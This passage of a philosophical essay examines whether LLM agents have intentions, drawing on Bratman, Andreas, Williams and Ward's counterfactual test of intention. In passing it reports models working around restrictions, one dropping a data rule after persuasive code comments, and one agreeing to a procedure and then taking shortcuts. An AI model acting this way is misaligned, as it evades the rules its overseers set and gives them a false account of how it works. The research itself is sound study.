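Treating each conversation as a separate agent suits planning agents fairly well, since the task and the plan are both in the context of one session. But it rules out most long-term intentions. If the invoice agent promises to check tomorrow's invoices and a new session checks them, a different agent has kept the promise. The appeal to pleasing the user is weak for another reason. Almost any output could be an attempt to please someone, so the appeal would explain something only if it helped predict what the model does in a new situation.

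Goldstein and Levinstein raise other doubts about agents in particular. The user sets the goal, each session starts without memories, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of aims. An assigned goal isn't much of a problem, because an employee can intend to finish a project that someone else chose. The lack of memories is also less of a problem now that many agents keep notes between sessions. The doubt about a patchwork is harder to dismiss. For example, GPT-5 mini resisted pressure to change its goal in a trading simulation, but it gave up a rule about data when the code contained comments with arguments for privacy.

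### Imitating someone who plans

A sceptic can explain plans without any intentions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training on text teaches a model to continue a document as its writer would.
2. People who write down a plan often go on to describe carrying it out.
3. A model with no aims of its own would therefore write plans and continue with steps that match them.

If this is right, a match between an agent's plan and its later steps is poor evidence of an intention.

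Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, studied this kind of imitation using an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed all of them, including any that contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. A probe could still identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's activations at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for one type, the model wrote as that type 89% of the time.

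Andreas concludes that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever seems to have written a text, and that these inferences shape what the model writes next. The inferred intentions relate to the text as a writer's own intentions would. But the model as a whole is not an agent with those intentions. The encyclopedia model's articles contradicted one another, so none of the authors' beliefs were its own.

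On this account, a model acquires an intention after writing it down, whereas a person usually has the intention first. A model picks each word partly at random, so chance may decide the first step of a plan, and the model then continues as someone who had that step in mind would. Andreas points out that the effect on the rest of the text is the same as if the intention had come first. This may be why the grid-world agent acted on reasoning that researchers had copied in from another decision.

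On a role-play view, any intention belongs to the character the model is playing, as Hamlet's intentions belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. The investment experiments with o4-mini fit this view. The model cut funding to a failing division when it played a finance executive, but supported one when it played a vice-president whose career depended on it. The vice-president's personal stakes, which only the character had, could explain the difference.

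Acting is an imperfect comparison, however, because an actor who plays a surgeon doesn't operate on anyone, whereas an agent that plays a programmer changes real files and has to deal with unscripted errors. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. They would say that an agent has an intention if it keeps finding ways to complete its plan, whether or not the behaviour began as imitation.

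The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" as an agent with beliefs and desires is such an agent (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that explaining language models in terms of beliefs and desires works better than describing their physical workings or their design. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) formalises a similar idea by treating coherent intentions as consistent patterns of behaviour.

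List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. The standard is stricter if the intention has to predict behaviour better than other explanations do. Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching them even when its plan put patching first. An intention to follow the plan would predict the wrong order in that case, but a habit of reproducing bugs first predicts the order it used under both plans.

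The sceptic's argument from imitation also covers only part of how current agents learn. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, whether or not its output resembles human writing. This can teach a model to do more than imitate, although what it learns could as easily be habits as intentions.

### Predicting an action and intending it

A model might represent its next action without intending it, because it might only be predicting what it will do. In *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams explains the difference with the example of someone who finds no beer in the fridge. If they believed there was beer, they should change the belief, but if they intend there to be beer, they should go and buy some.

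The same difference could show up in the invoice agent. Suppose it has written that it will reproduce the bug first, and then notices that it has already edited the date function. If the statement was a prediction, the agent only needs to correct it, but if it was an intention, the agent should undo the edit and write the test.

Williams looks for five marks of intention in two kinds of internal state, function vectors and output features. A function vector is a pattern of activations that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that these vectors work even in contexts unlike the ones they came from. In one of Williams's examples, adding the vector for opposites while a model reads "common" makes it answer "rare". An output feature promotes a particular output, as the "rabbit" feature did when Claude 3.5 Haiku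 wrote its couplet.

| Mark of intention | What it requires | What Williams finds |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state guides behaviour rather than recording facts | Both kinds of state affect the output, but they may play a different role while the model is still reading its prompt |
| Distance in time | The state can concern the near or distant future | Some states become active several words ahead |
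| Abstraction | The state can leave details open | A function vector can apply to many words |
| Commitment | The state settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Rival options stay active |
| Planning | The state leads to means and limits other intentions | The planned rhyme shapes the words before it |

The paper's abstract, on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*, describes the result as mixed, with states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. The evidence on abstraction may be weaker than it first looked, because Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. What looks like one general instruction may therefore be several narrower ones. Opielka et al.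 also found other vectors that represent the concept more stably.

Guiding behaviour may not be enough for a state to represent an aim, either. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) points out that a heartbeat reliably distributes oxygen without representing an instruction to do so, which makes the heart what Ward calls a mere trigger. On Ward's account, a state represents an outcome only if it can help to bring that outcome about through different behaviours. By this standard, a written step that always produces the same test command could be a trigger. If the step leads the agent to write a short script when the usual test won't run, there is a better case that it represents the aim of reproducing the bug.

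These internal states fit commitment less well than they fit the other marks of intention. Someone who intends to spend a week's holiday in Denmark does not usually also intend to spend that week in Thailand. But before Haiku wrote the second line of its couplet, features for other possible endings, such as "habit", were active alongside the one for "rabbit". All of them influenced what came next, and if the model wrote the couplet ten times, it might sometimes end it with another word.

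Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people often keep a backup plan in mind. A traveller may book a refundable ticket in case the trip is cancelled, so the backup plan affects how they carry out the main one. Rival options in a model might similarly affect how it carries out its main plan.

A model's change of plan is only partly like a person's. A person normally turns to Plan B because something has gone wrong with Plan A, while a model may end up with a different rhyme just because of a random choice between words. Once the model has written a word, that word is in its context and the choice is settled. Writing down a plan could settle a larger choice for an agent in the same way. The agent's activations might leave several approaches open until it writes one down, in which case the commitment would be in the text.

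### What if the goal were already met?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that can be applied without looking inside the model. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were that outcome already guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

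Suppose that correct invoices are worth 100 points to the invoice agent and that the effort of fixing them subtracts 10, so fixing them is worth 90 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the invoices were going to be correct anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, and the agent would have no reason to act. It therefore intends to correct the invoices. Suppose the patch also shortens a log file, which is worth nothing to the agent. If the log were going to be shorter anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still have a reason to apply the patch, so the shorter log is only a side effect.

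An observer usually can't see what an agent values, so Ward, MacDermott and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a model of the situation and $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ the way the agent acts in it. Let $\mathcal{M}_Y$ be the same situation with a set of outcomes $Y$ already secured. The agent's behaviour is evidence that it intended those outcomes if

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_Y)$$

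The full definition also requires $Y$ to be as small as possible, so that it excludes side effects. The behavioural version matches the original definition exactly only if the agent always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

They tried this on GPT-4, a 2023 model, in a few short conversations. When told to make the user say "banana", the model hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user had said "banana", but not when the user said "apple" instead. By this test, it intended the user to say "banana". When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", the model first worked towards "monkey", then moved on. The definition therefore covers means as well as final goals.

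The definition can give misleading results when the prompt that secures the outcome also changes something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied simply, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user said so. Alternatively, the remark may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

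This kind of experiment could separate intention from habit in coding agents. An experimenter could give the invoice agent a working test that already reproduces the bug. If the agent uses it and moves on, it probably intended to write its own test as a way to reproduce the bug. If it writes another one anyway, writing tests may just be part of its routine. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction when the bug report was already informative, which looks like the first pattern, but nobody varied that information experimentally.

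Ward, MacDermott and colleagues say their definition does not cover intentions for the future, the kind that interest Bratman. An agent could change its plan at every step and still pass the test if it stopped once the goal was met. The behavioural version also applies very widely. A thermostat would pass a simple version of the test because it stops heating when the room is warm. Ward and colleagues therefore consider the definition more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a rational agent.

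### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue more generally that looking inside a model can't establish what mental states it has. Different mental states can look alike until circumstances change, and studies of internal states usually cover too few circumstances to tell them apart. So researchers need to start with behaviour in many settings and use it to interpret what they find inside.

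Belief and acceptance are one such pair. A person may accept that a bridge is safe for the purpose of a quick crossing without believing it, and would check if more depended on it. If a probe finds "the bridge is safe" in a model's activations, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the model believes it or only accepts it. Raising the stakes and watching what the model does would help distinguish the two. Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's training or standing instructions, its prompts, its tools and the history in its context.

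Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence, because researchers have much better access to a model's workings than to a person's. Behaviour can mislead too, for example when an agent's habits happen to match its plan.

The best internal experiments combine the two kinds of evidence. For example, Ma and Rui swapped activations between prompts and then checked whether the model's rhyme changed. Friedman and Duede compare such work to studying one ostrich feather and expecting to learn about flight. Their objection still applies to the range of the evidence, since all the prompts asked for the same kind of poem.

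### Whose intention would it be?

An agent's intentions may lie outside its language model. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps its observations, goals and plans in a text file. The surrounding program selects relevant entries and passes them to the language model, which writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

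Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have beliefs and desires according to most theories of belief and desire. The sentences in the agents' files have meanings, affect what the agents do, and combine roughly as beliefs and desires are supposed to. They write that the agents' "language of thought is English". The argument is mainly about beliefs and desires, but it could extend to intentions if the stored plans have the right effects.

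Calling a file a plan doesn't give it those effects. Codex's planning tool only recorded a list of steps. The program in Smallville also feeds the stored plans back into later decisions.

For a harder test, suppose the invoice agent keeps its four steps in a file, and a hook stops it from editing the date function until a reproduction test has run. The model tries to patch the function early. The hook blocks the edit, and the model rereads the file and writes the test. There are three candidates for what intended to reproduce the bug first:

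- *The model.* It tried to skip the step, so at that moment it showed no commitment to the order. With a different plan in the file, it might have worked just as readily towards something else.
- *The character.* The careful programmer who seems to have written the plan intended to reproduce the bug first. But the same character then tried to patch early, and it was the hook that prevented this.
- *The whole system.* Model, file and hook together kept to the order, rejected an option that conflicted with it and found a way to carry out the next step.

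The whole system has the best claim to having intentions here, but only if it can also reconsider its plan. If the missing package makes the test impossible and the hook still blocks every edit, the system is stuck, and its persistence would not be an intention. If the model can amend the plan and the hook follows the amended version, the system can reconsider for good reasons. But the model could also amend the plan whenever a step was inconvenient, so the system needs some control over when changes are allowed. The override provides this control in Bratman's planning machine.

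It also matters who set up the hook. A person who locks their phone in a drawer so they can work is carrying out their own intention, but if an employer takes the phone away, the restriction reflects the employer's intention. Similarly, if the user wrote the plan and a developer wrote the hook, the agent may only be working within other people's commitments. The case that the agent has its own intention is stronger if it chose the plan and then set up the hook itself.

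### Which of Bratman's roles do agents fill?

Bratman describes several roles that intentions play, and an agent's plans may play some of them and not others. We can therefore ask which of these roles the plans play, a narrower question than whether the agent has intentions.

Agents' plans have some of the persistence expected of intentions. Agents in the graph-search game behaved more steadily when they kept a plan for several steps, and GPT-6.1 Sol usually kept its workplace promises when someone without the authority to cancel them tried to, provided it had instructions about who could. But current agents' persistence often depends on text that the scaffold may summarise or drop. Intentions should also give way to new evidence, and many agents carried on with an old plan after the facts had changed, while some repeated actions that were failing.

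The evidence is weakest on whether having a plan stops an agent from considering rival options. Agents often departed even from plans they had written themselves, though some of those departures may have been improvements. The pressure tests are closer to Bratman's idea, because they offered agents an attractive alternative, and several 2025 models ignored it. But that alternative was a different goal, and an agent could keep its goal while still reconsidering every decision about how to reach it. A better test would be to offer an agent a slightly better method after it had started on another, and check whether it considered switching only when the gain justified the disruption.

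Of the roles that intentions play, agents are best at reasoning about means. They turn vague steps into specific commands, and often find another tool when one fails. But some couldn't find the alternative they needed in a large library of functions. The models that worked around restrictions found effective means but didn't exclude those that broke the rules.

This uneven pattern is a reason to be careful with the word "intention". People who intend to follow a plan usually rule out conflicting actions, so a reader told that an agent intends to follow a plan will probably expect the same of it, but this is the expectation the agent is least likely to meet.

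### Can an agent plan irrationally?

Bratman's roles describe what intentions do, but people who plan are also subject to norms. Someone who intends to be in two places at once is making a mistake, as is someone who intends to catch a flight but never works out how to reach the airport. Williams notes that these norms also have causal effects, since people tend to avoid inconsistent intentions partly because such intentions are irrational. A program could avoid inconsistent plans without being subject to any norm, just as a calculator gives consistent answers without being obliged to.

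Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's claim that a state is a belief only if its owner ought to revise it in response to strong evidence. Since nobody is obliged to do what they can't do, believers must be able to revise their beliefs. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, which might seem to rule out beliefs, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still revise temporary states in response to what it reads in its context.

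A parallel argument about intentions would require that an agent can reconsider its plan when it learns the plan can't work. Many agents can do this at least some of the time. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, usually handed back impossible subgoals once it had the relevant facts about the game. But this ability is only a necessary condition in the argument. It doesn't show that the model was obliged to abandon the subgoal, or at fault when it didn't.

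People may still have practical reasons to treat agents as subject to norms. Friedman and Duede discuss a view called mindshaping, on which describing someone as having an intention helps make them act as if they have one. A colleague who hears "but you said you'd test it first" is likely to explain themselves or go back and run the test. This would work with agents only if they responded to such criticism reliably, and not just with an apology. Shin's experiment, in which a 2025 model agreed to a procedure and then took shortcuts, is a reason to doubt that they would.

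One can judge a plan by these norms without blaming the agent. A plan that books two meetings at the same hour is bad whether a person, a language model or a simple scheduling program wrote it, and a user can reject it for that reason alone. If the agent acts on it anyway and someone misses a meeting, the people who built the agent or chose to rely on it may be the ones responsible.
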